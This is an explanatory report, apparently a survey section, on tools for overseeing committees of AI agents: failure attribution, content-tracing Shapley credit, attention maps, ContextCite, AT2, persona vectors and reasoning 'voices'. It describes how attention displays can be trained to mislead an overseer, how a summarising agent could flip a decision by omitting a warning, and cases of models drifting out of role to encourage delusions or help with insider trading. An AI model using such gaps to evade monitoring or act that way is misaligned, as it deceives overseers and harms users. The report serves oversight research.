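The error-propagation figures are more relevant to a committee's decision, which may have no known right answer, but they depend on which model is the judge. With three other models as the judge, Liao and colleagues found the right step in about 40% of the short logs and 25% to 29% of the long ones. Small differences between methods also mean little on so few logs. Liao and colleagues' lead of 3.45 percentage points over the previous best result on long logs is a difference of two logs out of 58. Even the best method names the wrong step in half of the short logs and two-thirds of the long ones, so an overseer should treat its answer as a suggestion about where to start reading.

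Knowing which steps depend on which is not enough to identify who made a mistake. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) give an example in *BLADE*. A program correctly finds that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error ends up in the final answer. All three steps are linked, but only the misreading introduced an error. For each step, their software selects up to two earlier steps that the agent probably relied on. It then uses a model to classify whether the agent used them faithfully, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one.

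In tests on 1,228 failed runs, without access to the right answers, this method found the decisive step more often than an all-at-once judge using the same model, by 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points depending on the set of runs. In a comparison on four of the five sets, links alone helped on only some, while adding the findings about how agents used their sources raised accuracy on all four. If the night-light Chair had misread a correct warning from the Sceptic, a display of links would have connected the Sceptic to the bad decision, and the overseer would have needed a check like this one to see that the Sceptic was not at fault.

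Most of those runs come from a larger dataset, Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted errors into successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed. This method gives the labels firmer support than an expert's opinion, but it can also leave clues that have nothing to do with understanding the failure. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested judges given extra training on such labels. They beat GPT-4.1 by 41 percentage points, but they had learned to look for the place where one system's written reasoning stops. Adding more reasoning on the task after that place lowered the judges' accuracy by up to 99 points. Before relying on a trained judge, an overseer should test it on failures from the same system with independently established causes.

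### Blame for a failure and influence on a decision

A decisive error can exist only in a run that failed. The original night-light run has none, because the Chair was right to hold the release, but the Sceptic and the Lawyer still influenced that decision.

In the version where the lamp overheats, the two questions have different answers. The decisive error is the Sceptic's failure to report the missing test, but the Advocate's message persuaded the Chair to release the lamp, and everything in that message may have been true. Assigning blame means comparing a message with what the agent should have written, while measuring influence means comparing it with silence, or with what the agent would usually have written, as in a replay. An agent can therefore deserve blame for a message that influenced nobody, because the message left out information that would have changed the decision.

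Assigning blame also requires a rule for choosing among several mistakes, and these rules differ. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which a web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions for a programming puzzle, the orchestrator passed them on unchecked, and an assistant then made up a solution. They blame the assistant because, by their account, correcting either of the first two steps would not have been enough, and correcting the assistant's step would have reduced the failure most. Someone responsible for the web-browsing agent might still want to know that its incomplete definitions were the first mistake.

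These methods therefore need a warning when their results are displayed. Wang and colleagues say that people should use their method to help analyse failures, not to hold anyone accountable automatically. A label such as "probable first mistake" would be safer for an overseer than "responsible persona", and it would not suggest that the agent had the most influence.

### Following the content backwards

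Semantic Cooperative Games, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, can also deal with decisions that nobody regards as failures. It needs a list of the points that matter in the output, with a weight for each. For the night light, these might be "hold the release until the lamp passes an overheating test" and "get the result before 1 March". The software then works backwards:

1. A language model divides the messages into units of meaning, which are small statements such as "the file contains no overheating test". Different wordings of the same statement count as one unit.
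2. Starting from the points that matter, the model links each unit to its sources in what the agent had read. A unit may be new, in which case it has no source. It may preserve an earlier unit, or it may derive from one or more of them. The software records which agent made each link.
3. The software finds the smallest sets of links that are enough to support each point, and replaces the links in each set with the agents that made them.
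4. It removes any set of agents that contains a smaller sufficient set. This step is called absorption.
5. It calculates Shapley values, counting a group of agents as able to support a point if the group contains at least one of the remaining sets.

In Jiang and colleagues' example, agent A supplies a background fact and B supplies the key evidence. C rewrites the evidence as a prompt. D combines A's fact and B's evidence in a longer summary. E uses B's evidence to write the only point that matters in the output. Tracing back from this point may produce two sets of agents, {B, E} and {B, C, E}, but B and E are enough without C. In logical terms, "B and E, or B and C and E" means the same as "B and E", so {B, E} absorbs {B, C, E}. Because the point needs both B and E, each gets half of its weight, and A, C and D get none.

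The calculation takes another step when different agents could have supplied the same content. In the night-light run, the Chair needed either the Sceptic's report of the missing test or the Lawyer's. The sufficient sets are therefore {Sceptic, Chair} and {Lawyer, Chair}, and neither contains the other. If each name stands for 1 when that agent takes part and 0 when it doesn't, the support for "hold" is

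f = (Sceptic × Chair) + (Lawyer × Chair) − (Sceptic × Lawyer × Chair).

The subtraction keeps f at 1 when all three take part. The agents in each term share that term's coefficient equally. The Sceptic gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and so does the Lawyer, while the Chair gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3. The date needs the Advocate and the Chair, who get 1/2 each. If both points have a weight of 1, the credit comes out like this:

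| Persona | Hold and test | Before 1 March | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sceptic | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Lawyer | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Chair | 2/3 | 1/2 | 7/6 |

The Advocate gets three times as much credit as the Sceptic, although the Chair rejected the Advocate's main argument, because the table gives the date the same weight as the decision to hold. If "hold" had a weight of 9, the Sceptic would get 1.5 and the Advocate would still get 0.5. An overseer needs to see the weights next to the scores, and preferably be able to change them. The Chair comes first only because it wrote the decision, so it makes more sense to compare the advisers with one another than with the Chair.

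### Tests of the method

Jiang and colleagues prove that their values equal the ordinary Shapley values if the result depends only on which agents take part, not on their order, and the trace shows everything relevant. They tested the method on 50 medical questions from the HealthBench benchmark, using a system they had designed to meet these conditions. Three agents worked on separate parts of a question without interacting, and the system merged their answers.

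For comparison, the researchers scored all seven possible groups of agents, which took an average of 95.9 model calls per question. Tracing the content took 13.7 calls, or 85.7% fewer. The rank correlation between the two sets of values was 0.814, compared with 0.575 for leave-one-out. Asking a model directly for each agent's share took as many calls as tracing but had a correlation of 0.479, so the intermediate steps seem to improve the estimates. With four agents, tracing took 93.3% fewer calls than scoring every group, but the correlation fell to 0.665.

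The result is encouraging for the calculation but less so for conversations, because these agents never replied to one another. The researchers also left out points on which the scoring model gave inconsistent verdicts. In a check of 206 points, 22% got a split verdict across three runs for at least one group of agents.

In one of the method's mistakes, two agents had recognised a skin infection from the patient's symptoms, one as a "strong suspicion" and the other as a definite diagnosis. Either was enough to support the point, but the method recorded only the suspicion. This kind of mistake would matter a great deal in a committee. If the method made it with the night light and overlooked the Lawyer's report, the Sceptic's credit for "hold" would rise from 1/6 to 1/2 and the Lawyer's would fall to zero. The overseer might then wrongly conclude that the decision depended on the Sceptic.

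### Agents with little content and great power

A second experiment used teams whose members did build on one another's work, with 50 cases for each of four tasks. The researchers calculated content credit from the normal runs, then planted errors in one agent's output at a time and measured how far the final score dropped. For medium and strong errors, the average rank correlation between the credit and the drops was 0.868. But each correlation compares only five agents, and one of them only passed text on and scored zero on both measures, which makes the two measures more likely to agree.

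Some agents did not fit the pattern. In the team that answered medical safety questions, the agent that chose the patient's next action received 22% of the content credit but accounted for 78% of the total loss when the researchers removed the agents one at a time. The mismatch was greater in two other systems, where the researchers gave agents disruptive instructions. In one, a chain of five agents, the last two only combined and presented the others' work, so they received little content credit, but disrupting either made the score fall sharply. In the other, the same happened with an agent that merged the work of several specialists and tidied the format.

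Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the agents' position. An agent near the end can rewrite or override the others' work even if it normally adds nothing. An agent that sums up a debate for the judge is in the same position. It might get little or no content credit for a faithful summary, but it could reverse the night-light decision by not mentioning the missing test. A display of content credit should therefore also show which agents every message has to pass through, or the overseer may neglect the persona that could do the most harm.

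### Whether a model can identify the sources

The whole method assumes that a language model can tell where each unit of meaning came from. Jiang and colleagues offer a standard for this. A set of earlier units P supports a new unit s if removing P from the agent's context x makes s much less likely:

p(s | x) − p(s | x without P) ≥ δ,

where δ is a chosen threshold. The software doesn't test every link in this way. It relies on the model to recognise the links by reading.

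The researchers tested 160 of the links by removing the supposed sources and having the agent write its message again. As a control, they also rewrote the context without changing its meaning. The unit appeared 96% of the time after the control edit and 2% after they removed its sources. By their criteria, this confirmed 149 of the 160 links, or 93%. Of 159 units that the model had labelled as new, 154 still appeared when the agent saw none of the other agents' work.

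This is good evidence that the links the model reports are usually real, at least for teams like these. It doesn't show how many links the model misses, and a missing link caused the mistake with the skin infection. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also wrote the new messages, edited the contexts and judged whether the unit was present, so it may miss the same things at each step. The check also requires re-running individual messages, which an overseer with only a recording can't do.

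An overseer can instead have several models trace the same recording. When the researchers replaced the model that did the tracing with each of four others, the rankings of the agents stayed similar, and their rank correlations with the original ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. The links varied much more. For three of the four replacements, no more than 10% of the links found by either the replacement or the original were found by both. One reason is that models divide the text differently. One may treat a patient's bleeding risk and the resulting change of dose as a single unit, while another treats them as two. A ranking of personas is therefore more trustworthy than the detailed diagram of links behind it.

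The recording also has to contain what each agent read. According to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), the TraceElephant dataset stores the context for every step, while the logs in Who&When contain only what the agents produced. Without the context, a tracing model might link the Chair's decision to a message that never reached the Chair.

Some influence can't be traced even in a complete record, because it leaves no content to follow. Jiang and colleagues mention support that is implicit, negated or hidden by later text. If a question from the Sceptic led the Lawyer to open the file, the method, like the similarity rule in AgentLens, would probably give the question no credit and label the gap as the Lawyer's new contribution.

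## Displays of what happens inside the model

When the Sceptic and the Lawyer report the same missing test, their messages may not show whose report the Chair relied on. Software with access to the model's computation can provide further evidence by estimating how much each message in the Chair's context contributed to the word "hold". It can also measure which character an agent's activations resemble while the agent writes, and this may not be the character in its prompt.

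### Attention maps

As a language model writes each token, every attention head (one of many small units in each layer of the network) divides a total weight of 1 among the earlier tokens. An attention map colours the earlier text by these weights. To compare whole messages, a display can add up the weights on each message's tokens and average the totals over all heads.

If the map for "hold" coloured the Lawyer's message most strongly, an overseer might conclude that this message led to the decision. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that kind of inference, mainly on small networks called BiLSTMs, which read a text in both directions. They deleted words one at a time, ranked the words by how much each deletion changed the model's output, and compared this ranking with the attention weights. The average agreement for film reviews was only 0.30, where 1 means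 the same order and 0 means no relation. They also changed the weights while keeping the text the same. In one negative review, the model attended heavily to the word "waste", but replacing its weights with a set that emphasised "was" left the prediction unchanged.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected to the second experiment. The parts of a model that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest of the network, so weights set by hand, separately for each text, don't show what a real model would attend to. In their view, attention offers "an explanation; not the explanation".

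"Attention is not not Explanation" proposes several tests of attention weights. The first makes all the weights equal. A classifier of news stories did almost as well with equal weights as with learned ones (0.960 against 0.964 on an accuracy score that runs up to 1), so its learned weights could explain little about its predictions. Another test gives the learned weights to a simpler model that looks at each word without its neighbours. On hospital notes about diabetes, this model scored 0.753 with the learned weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a second network trained to make the same predictions with different attention. On notes about anaemia, however, the second network's weights did as well as the originals.

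Attention can therefore carry information about which words matter. But an overseer who wants to know whose message changed the outcome needs attention to agree with the effects of deletion, and Wiegreffe and Pinter found the earlier paper's evidence against such agreement convincing. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the dispute mostly concerned BiLSTMs with a single attention mechanism, rather than the transformers behind current language models. It also describes how to train a model to put little attention on words it demonstrably relies on, so a developer could use an attention map to mislead.

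A practical compromise is to use the map to choose what to test. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), for example, treats attention over the sentences of a legal case as a partial explanation, then removes the sentences with the most attention and checks whether the prediction changes.

### Removing parts of the context

Input attribution measures the effect of removal directly. An influential version is ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) presented in a paper of the same name. It works in four steps:

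1. The user picks a statement in the model's response, such as "hold". The software divides the context into sources, usually sentences, but they could also be whole messages.
2. The software removes a random selection of sources and computes the probability that the model would still write the chosen statement. It repeats this, typically 32 to 256 times.
3. It converts each probability p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, and fits an equation of the form b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … to the results. Each v is 1 if that source was present and 0 if it was not.
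4. Each w is the score of one source. The fitting method pushes small scores to zero, because usually only a few sources matter.

Counterfactual replay has to generate many new decisions and count them. ContextCite instead measures the probability of the words already in the record, so one pass through the model gives a number without sampling noise. However, a removal may lower the probability of "hold" only because the model would now write "delay" for the same decision. A developer can reduce this problem by making the Chair end with one of two fixed words.

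The night-light case shows how the equation handles repeated points. As before, let the probability of "hold" be 0.8 if the Sceptic, the Lawyer or both speak, and 0.2 if neither does. If the software tries every combination equally often and doesn't shrink the scores, the Sceptic and the Lawyer each get 1.39 and the Advocate gets 0. Converting the equation back to probabilities gives:

| Messages in the Chair's context | Actual probability of "hold" | Probability from the equation |
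|---|---|---|
| Neither the Sceptic's nor the Lawyer's | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| One of them | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The equal scores are more informative than the leave-one-out scores, which are 0 for both advisers. But the equation adds the effects, so it wrongly predicts that removing only the Lawyer would make "hold" less likely. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that adding effects often works well for sentences in articles. It may work less well for debates, where personas repeat one another. An overseer can check the equation by removing new combinations of personas and comparing the actual probabilities with the predicted ones.

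In tests on news summaries and two kinds of question answering, ContextCite with 32 removals did at least as well as attention averaged over heads, similarity of meaning and leave-one-out. Averaged attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so an attention map that works for one model may not work for another. ContextCite also ranked hostile instructions hidden in the context as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. If someone planted an instruction in the test reports and the Sceptic copied it into a message, ContextCite would be a good way to find it.

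Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish the sources that caused a statement from those that support it. If the Chair misread the Lawyer's warning as permission to sell the lamp, no message would support the resulting decision, but removing the Lawyer's message would still show that the decision came from it. Tracing content backwards can miss such a case if the tracing model searches only for matching statements.

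### Learning which attention heads to trust

ContextCite has to repeat its removals for every new response. AT2, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) describe in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, avoids this by learning how well each attention head predicts the effect of removal. The score of a source is

score = θ₁ × (attention from head 1) + θ₂ × (attention from head 2) + …,

where each attention value is the head's total weight on the source, averaged over the words of the chosen statement. The software learns the coefficients θ once for each model by masking random parts of many contexts, so that no head can attend to them.

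In one of their examples, Phi-3.5-mini was asked how long a football player's shortest field goal had been. It answered, then added a sentence listing the distances of all three of his field goals. For that sentence, one attention head attended to the three distances in the match report, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. Averaging all the heads gave the highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

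Suppose the Chair's model had only two heads. Head A looks for relevant evidence, and head B mostly attends to whatever came last:

| | Sceptic's message | Lawyer's message |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from head A | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Attention from head B | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Plain average | 0.325 | 0.425 |
| AT2 score with θ = 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B | 0.545 | 0.245 |

The plain average puts the Lawyer first only because the Lawyer spoke last.

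Training AT2 took about as much computation as 64,000 passes through the model. Once trained, it attributed a response in less than half the time of one pass. Its scores were about as accurate as those from a method like ContextCite with many removals, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging failed. Coefficients learned from general examples worked about as well as those learned from the task at hand. The tests covered summaries, factual questions and opinions, but not debates between personas, so a developer should check the scores on some transcripts before relying on them.

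Both methods estimate the probability of a statement given everything the model wrote before it. If the Chair writes "The overheating test is missing, so we will hold", the first half already makes "hold" likely, and removing the Sceptic's message may barely change that probability, so the overseer should attribute the whole sentence, not just that word. The same problem arises if the Chair reasons at length before deciding, because the decision may depend mostly on that reasoning. AT2 can attribute the decision to sentences in the reasoning, but the overseer then has to attribute those sentences to the advisers.

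Like replays that re-run only the Chair, these scores also miss any influence that the Sceptic had through the Lawyer.

### How to find and test a persona vector

An agent can also change because the model stops playing its character, and attribution to messages doesn't reveal that. Persona vectors can provide evidence of it. As Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Assistant Axis*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced these vectors in 2025 to monitor and change traits such as sycophancy. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used a similar method on a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

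1. For each trait, another model wrote five pairs of contrasting system prompts. For empathy, one prompt asked for compassion and its opposite asked for detachment.
2. Llama answered the same 40 questions under each of the ten prompts, which gave 400 responses. One question asked how it would support a friend who had just lost a job.
3. A third model rated how strongly each response showed the trait, from 0 to 100. The researchers kept responses above 50 from the prompts for the trait and below 50 from the prompts for its opposite.
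4. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in each response, then over all the responses in each group.
5. They subtracted the average for the opposite from the average for the trait. The result is the persona vector.

Both groups answered the same questions, so much of what the activations encode about the subject cancels out in the subtraction.

A real network has thousands of activations in each layer, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the trait is scepticism. Two sceptical responses have average activations of (3, 5) and (5, 3), and two trusting ones have (0, 1) and (2, −1). The group averages are (4, 4) and (1, 0). Subtracting the trusting average from the sceptical one gives the persona vector v = (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5.

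To score a new message with activations a, the software projects them onto the vector:

s = (a · v) / ‖v‖,

where a · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers and ‖v‖ is the length of v. If the night-light Sceptic's message has activations of (4, 3), its score is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4)/5 = 4.8. An Advocate's message at (2, 1) scores 2. The sceptical group's average scores 5.6 and the trusting group's 0.6, so the Sceptic's message is close to the sceptical responses and the Advocate's is closer to the trusting ones.

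The score is a projection, so it omits any difference at right angles to the vector. Activations of (8, 0), for example, would also score 4.8, although they're far from (4, 3).

A high score alone doesn't establish that the direction has anything to do with scepticism. Sceptical responses might simply be longer, for example, and the vector might track length. Steering is a causal test of this. While the model writes, the software adds a multiple of the vector to its activations:

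new a = a + α × v/‖v‖.

With α = 5, the Advocate's activations move from (2, 1) to (5, 5), and the score rises from 2 to 7. If the model's writing becomes more sceptical as α increases and less sceptical as α decreases, the direction affects how sceptically the model writes. Very large values of α can simply make the text worse, so the researcher should test moderate ones.

### A map of characters

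The vectors above each describe one trait. Lu and colleagues mapped whole characters in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from "gamer" to "oracle", and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role. A judge model sorted the responses into full role-play, partial role-play and no role-play. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations separately over the full and partial role-play responses, which gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

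Principal component analysis identified the main differences between the roles. It finds the direction along which the role vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. In all three models, the first direction ran from fantastical characters, such as a bard or a ghost, to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The Assistant, the model's default character, was almost at the evaluator and consultant end.

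The Assistant Axis is a simpler measure of the same difference. It is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles. A high projection onto it means the model resembles its usual character.

Lu and colleagues tested the axis by steering models along it. When Qwen was prompted to play an economist and not steered, it still described itself as a language model made by Alibaba. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering models towards the Assistant made them less likely to comply with harmful requests from people who had asked them to play a harmful character.

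They also found that, in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code or writing but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. To test whether the drift contributed to harmful replies, the researchers used a form of counterfactual replay that changes the model's activations instead of a message. They replayed some conversations with the same user messages but stopped the projection from falling below a set value. In one conversation, Qwen had originally encouraged the user's delusions, but with the limit in place it nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.

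For an agent with an assigned persona, moving towards the Assistant can mean leaving its role. In one example, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker who helped with insider trading. Its projection fell at first, then rose back into the Assistant's usual range as the user asked for practical explanations. Qwen then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered earlier harmful questions. A committee's Advocate could similarly drop its role after several technical questions, even if nobody had persuaded it to.

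The user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis well, but not how far the model had moved along it since its previous response. A display should therefore compare an agent's messages with other responses to similar requests. Otherwise a change in the type of question could look like a gradual loss of character.

One axis isn't enough to identify a persona. "Angel" and "demon" lay about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. The axis would also be a poor way to tell the night-light advisers apart. Lu and colleagues found "lawyer" near the Assistant's end, and models often played such roles while still calling themselves AIs.

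### From scores to a chart

Karny and colleagues built two displays that make persona scores readable to a chatbot's designer or user. *Neural Transparency* shows the scores for a system prompt before the conversation begins. The software projects the activations at the prompt's last token onto eight vectors, including those for empathy, formality and sycophancy.

It then divides each result by the highest or lowest score the researchers got from prompts meant to produce an extreme. This puts every trait on a scale from −1 to 1. A score of −0.3 for empathy appears as 0.3 for "unempathetic" and 0 for "empathetic".

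A sunburst chart displays the results as two rings around the chatbot's picture. The inner ring is divided into desirable traits (green), harmful traits (red) and neutral traits (grey). Each trait has a wedge in the outer ring, which extends further outwards for a higher score. The chart's outline shows whether a few traits dominate, and pointing at a wedge brings up its percentage and a description.

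The chart doesn't show how reliable each wedge is. To check the scores, the researchers had another model write prompts for five levels of each trait. The level explained 73% to 90% of the variation in the scores for five of the traits, but only 34% for hallucination. Shorter prompts also tended to give more extreme scores for the same content. A display could make the less reliable wedges paler so that users don't trust every wedge equally.

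*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) extends the display to follow a conversation. The new display covers six traits and runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After each user message, the software reads the activations at the last token before the reply, so the chart can change before any of the reply appears.

A panel below the sunburst shows the history of one trait. Each turn adds a dot below the last, and the dot's horizontal position shows where the model lies between two opposites, such as sycophantic and honest. Selecting a dot shows that turn's sunburst and scrolls the chat to the message. The software also labels the message with the trait that changed most, for example, "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic". One message can shift several traits, so this label leaves out the smaller changes. In the researchers'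 trial, people who saw this version judged the chatbot's average scores more accurately than those who saw only the first chart.

The new scores did better when checked against prompts that asked for a trait at a known strength. That strength explained at least 90% of the variation in the scores for all six traits. But this check compares the scores with what the prompt asked for, not with how the model behaved. The researchers also simulated conversations with messages meant to bring out each trait. With an ordinary assistant prompt, messages meant to produce empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, while messages meant to produce sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06, a change an overseer might easily miss.

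### A proposal for multi-persona conversations

Both displays follow a single chatbot. Karny and colleagues suggest that a later version could monitor agents during long tasks. The design proposed below is for a committee of personas.

A conversation display would keep its lanes and messages and add a few short bars beside each message. The bars would show how closely the agent's activations matched each persona in the committee. To make the vectors, the developer would have the model answer many questions unrelated to the case, both as each persona and as the default Assistant. If m is the Assistant's average activation and v is a persona's average minus m, the score for a message with activations a could be

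s = (a − m) · v / ‖v‖².

On this scale, the Assistant's average is 0 and the persona's average is 1, which makes the bars easier to compare. The software could take one reading just before the agent writes, which reflects what the agent has read, and another averaged over the message, which also reflects what it has written.

The scores would be most useful when an agent changes its position, since a belief probe alone can't tell persuasion from a lapse in the role. These invented scores show how the bars might help if the night-light Advocate switched to "hold" in a second round:

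| What the Advocate writes | Advocate score | Sceptic score | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Release it; the shops need stock." | 0.9 | 0.1 | It is playing its role |
| "Hold it, but keep the March date." | 0.8 | 0.2 | It has changed its position within its role |
| "Hold it." | 0.1 | 0.1 | It has returned to the default character |
| "Hold it." | 0.2 | 0.9 | It has taken on the Sceptic's role |

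These would only be clues, because activations also depend on the subject being discussed. In the models that Lu and colleagues studied, differences between personas accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies. They think much of the rest reflects content and wording. An Advocate that discusses a missing test might therefore score higher on scepticism while still playing its role. The developer could measure this effect by having the Advocate concede points in other cases, and mark a message only when its score falls outside the range found in those cases.

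Software could follow the same scores through the reasoning of a single model, where no labels show who is speaking.

### What the internal measurements leave open

If the trace contains exactly what each agent read and wrote, an overseer who has the model can recompute its internal numbers by passing that text through it again, without having saved them during the original run. If the original model is closed, an open one can process the text instead, but the result describes the substitute, not the model that made the decision.

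The developer also has to make new vectors for each model. Lu and colleagues did not test frontier models or models that reason before answering, so their map may not apply to those models.

Persona vectors can also overlap. Suppose the Sceptic's vector is (3, 4) and the Lawyer's is (4, 3). Both have length 5, so the cosine of the angle between them is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/25 = 0.96. If the activations move 5 units along the Sceptic's direction, the Lawyer's projection rises by 4.8, although nothing specific to the Lawyer has changed. An overseer who sees two long bars might think the agent is combining two roles.

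The software can remove the part that two personas' vectors share. Suppose the Sceptic's vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the Lawyer's is (0.8, 0.6), so each has a length of 1 and their dot product is 0.96. Subtracting 0.96 times the Sceptic's vector from the Lawyer's leaves (0.224, −0.168), which is specific to the Lawyer. Its length is only 0.28, so small errors in the original vectors could change its direction considerably. When two personas are this similar, the display should show one bar for both.

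Even a clear persona signal doesn't show that the persona affected the decision. The Sceptic could score highly on scepticism while the Chair ignored its message. The Chair's own scepticism score could also rise as it writes "hold" because it is discussing a safety problem, whoever reported it.

An overseer with access to the model can investigate this by masking messages and steering the Chair's internal state. Suppose the Chair's score on the Sceptic's vector is 0.8 just before it decides, but 0.3 if the software masks the Sceptic's and the Lawyer's messages. The software then restores the messages but steers the Chair's score down to 0.3. If "hold" becomes much less likely, and steering by the same amount in random directions doesn't have this effect, the Chair's sceptical state probably contributed to the decision. If "hold" remains as likely as before, the advisers probably influenced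 the Chair through the facts they reported, without making it more like the Sceptic.

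## Several voices within one model's reasoning

Suppose the company drops its four personas and gives the test reports to a single reasoning model. Before answering, the model writes out its thinking: "The shops need stock by 1 March, so release the lamp. Wait, the file has no overheating test. If one catches fire, we could face legal claims. So hold it, and run the test before March." It then answers "hold".

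This text contains a case for release, an objection and a legal warning, much like the messages of the Advocate, the Sceptic and the Lawyer. But the trace has only one decision point and doesn't name any speakers, so an overseer first has to work out whether there is more than one voice and, if so, where each begins and ends.

### How a judge model finds voices

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that reasoning models do better partly because they simulate a conversation. They compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with four instruction-tuned models not trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-V3 shares a base model with R1, and Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct shares one with QwQ, which makes those comparisons fairer. All six models wrote out their reasoning on 8,262 problems in areas including logic, maths and science.

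Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, acted as the judge and counted four conversational behaviours in each text:

- Question and answer: the text asks something and then answers it.
- Perspective shift: it moves to a different idea, assumption or approach.
- Conflict of perspectives: it contradicts or corrects an earlier statement, as in "Wait, that can't be right".
- Reconciliation: it combines conflicting views into one conclusion.

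In the night-light text, the judge would probably count a conflict at "Wait" and a reconciliation at the end, where the model holds the lamp but keeps the March date.

The reasoning models showed these behaviours much more often. After controlling for the problem and text length, the share of texts with questions and answers was 34.5 percentage points higher for R1 than for V3, and 45.9 points higher for QwQ than for its instruction-tuned counterpart. For perspective shifts, the differences were 21.3 and 37.8 points. R1 also showed the behaviours more often on harder problems.

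The judge's counts agreed fairly well with a human rater's. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.756 across the four behaviours and four types of social role, such as asking for information or expressing disagreement. Among the four behaviours, agreement was highest for conflicts (0.864) and lowest for questions and answers (0.634). A second model, GPT-5.2, agreed with the judge more closely than the human rater did (0.875 on average), perhaps because language models classify such texts in some similar ways. An overseer should therefore not replace a human check with agreement between two judge models.

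Kim and colleagues also had the judge divide each text among separate perspectives, because counting behaviours doesn't show who is speaking. The judge decided how many perspectives there were, filled in a short personality questionnaire for each, described each one's expertise, and assigned every part of the text to one of them. It found five perspectives in R1's work on a chemistry problem, including a "critical verifier" that doubted earlier assumptions, but only one in V3's work on the same problem. *A Closer Look at the Societies of Thought Paper*, an independent commentary, estimates from the published charts that the reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives per text and the others 1.4.

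To check the judge, the researchers gave it 1,196 human debates with the speakers' names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the true numbers. It assigned 82% of the text to the right person in debates with two speakers, 76% with three and 69% with four. If it did equally well on the night-light text, a display with three coloured voices would show about a quarter of the words in the wrong colour.

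The debates had two to eight speakers, so this check could not measure how often the judge splits one person's thinking into several voices. The judge found only one perspective in V3's text, so it doesn't always do this, but that text had no disagreement to split. A developer could test the judge on essays in which one person argues both sides of a question, and count how many people it finds. The commentary also points out that the personality scores had less validation than the other measures.

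### Steering a conversational feature

If the conversational passages help a model reason, making them more frequent should improve its answers. Kim and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here a is the model's activations for one token and b is a constant. Each d is a direction, called a feature, and each f is how active that feature is. The network is trained to reproduce a closely while keeping nearly every f at zero, which is why the network is called sparse. Suppose the features include (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the activations are (3, 3). The network could add three times each of the first two, but it would tend to use three times (1, 1) because that takes only one feature.

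Researchers make a persona vector by choosing a trait and finding its direction, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces many directions, called features, that researchers must then interpret. Kim and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a smaller model derived from R1. For each feature, they gave a language model about 50 passages in which the feature was active and had it judge how many were conversational. They chose feature 30939, which is active on words such as "Oh!" when people take turns speaking. About 66% of its passages were conversational, which put it in the 99th percentile of all the features.

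They then steered the model by adding ten times the feature's direction to the activations at every token. The task was Countdown, a puzzle where the model has to reach a target by doing arithmetic with given numbers. On 1,024 puzzles, steering raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, while subtracting the same amount lowered it to 23.8%. In one puzzle, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without steering, it broke the rules by using other numbers, such as 2.5. With steering, it tried one combination after another, often starting with "Wait", until it found (46 + 54) + (52 − 77).

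Any disturbance might have made the model abandon a poor strategy, so the researchers also steered it with 300 random conversational features and 300 random non-conversational ones, each on 16 puzzles. The conversational features did better by an average of 4.2 percentage points, which suggests that being conversational helps. Feature 30939 did much better than either group, with a gain of 27.7 points, so something else about that feature probably matters too.

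Steering may simply make the model keep checking. The steered texts averaged 5.8 more checks of a result against the target, and checking each attempt and trying again helps in Countdown. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. Words such as "wait" are common in written reasoning and rare elsewhere, so a feature that responds only to the word can look like a feature for reasoning. The paper does not rule out features that respond to both the word and the reasoning.

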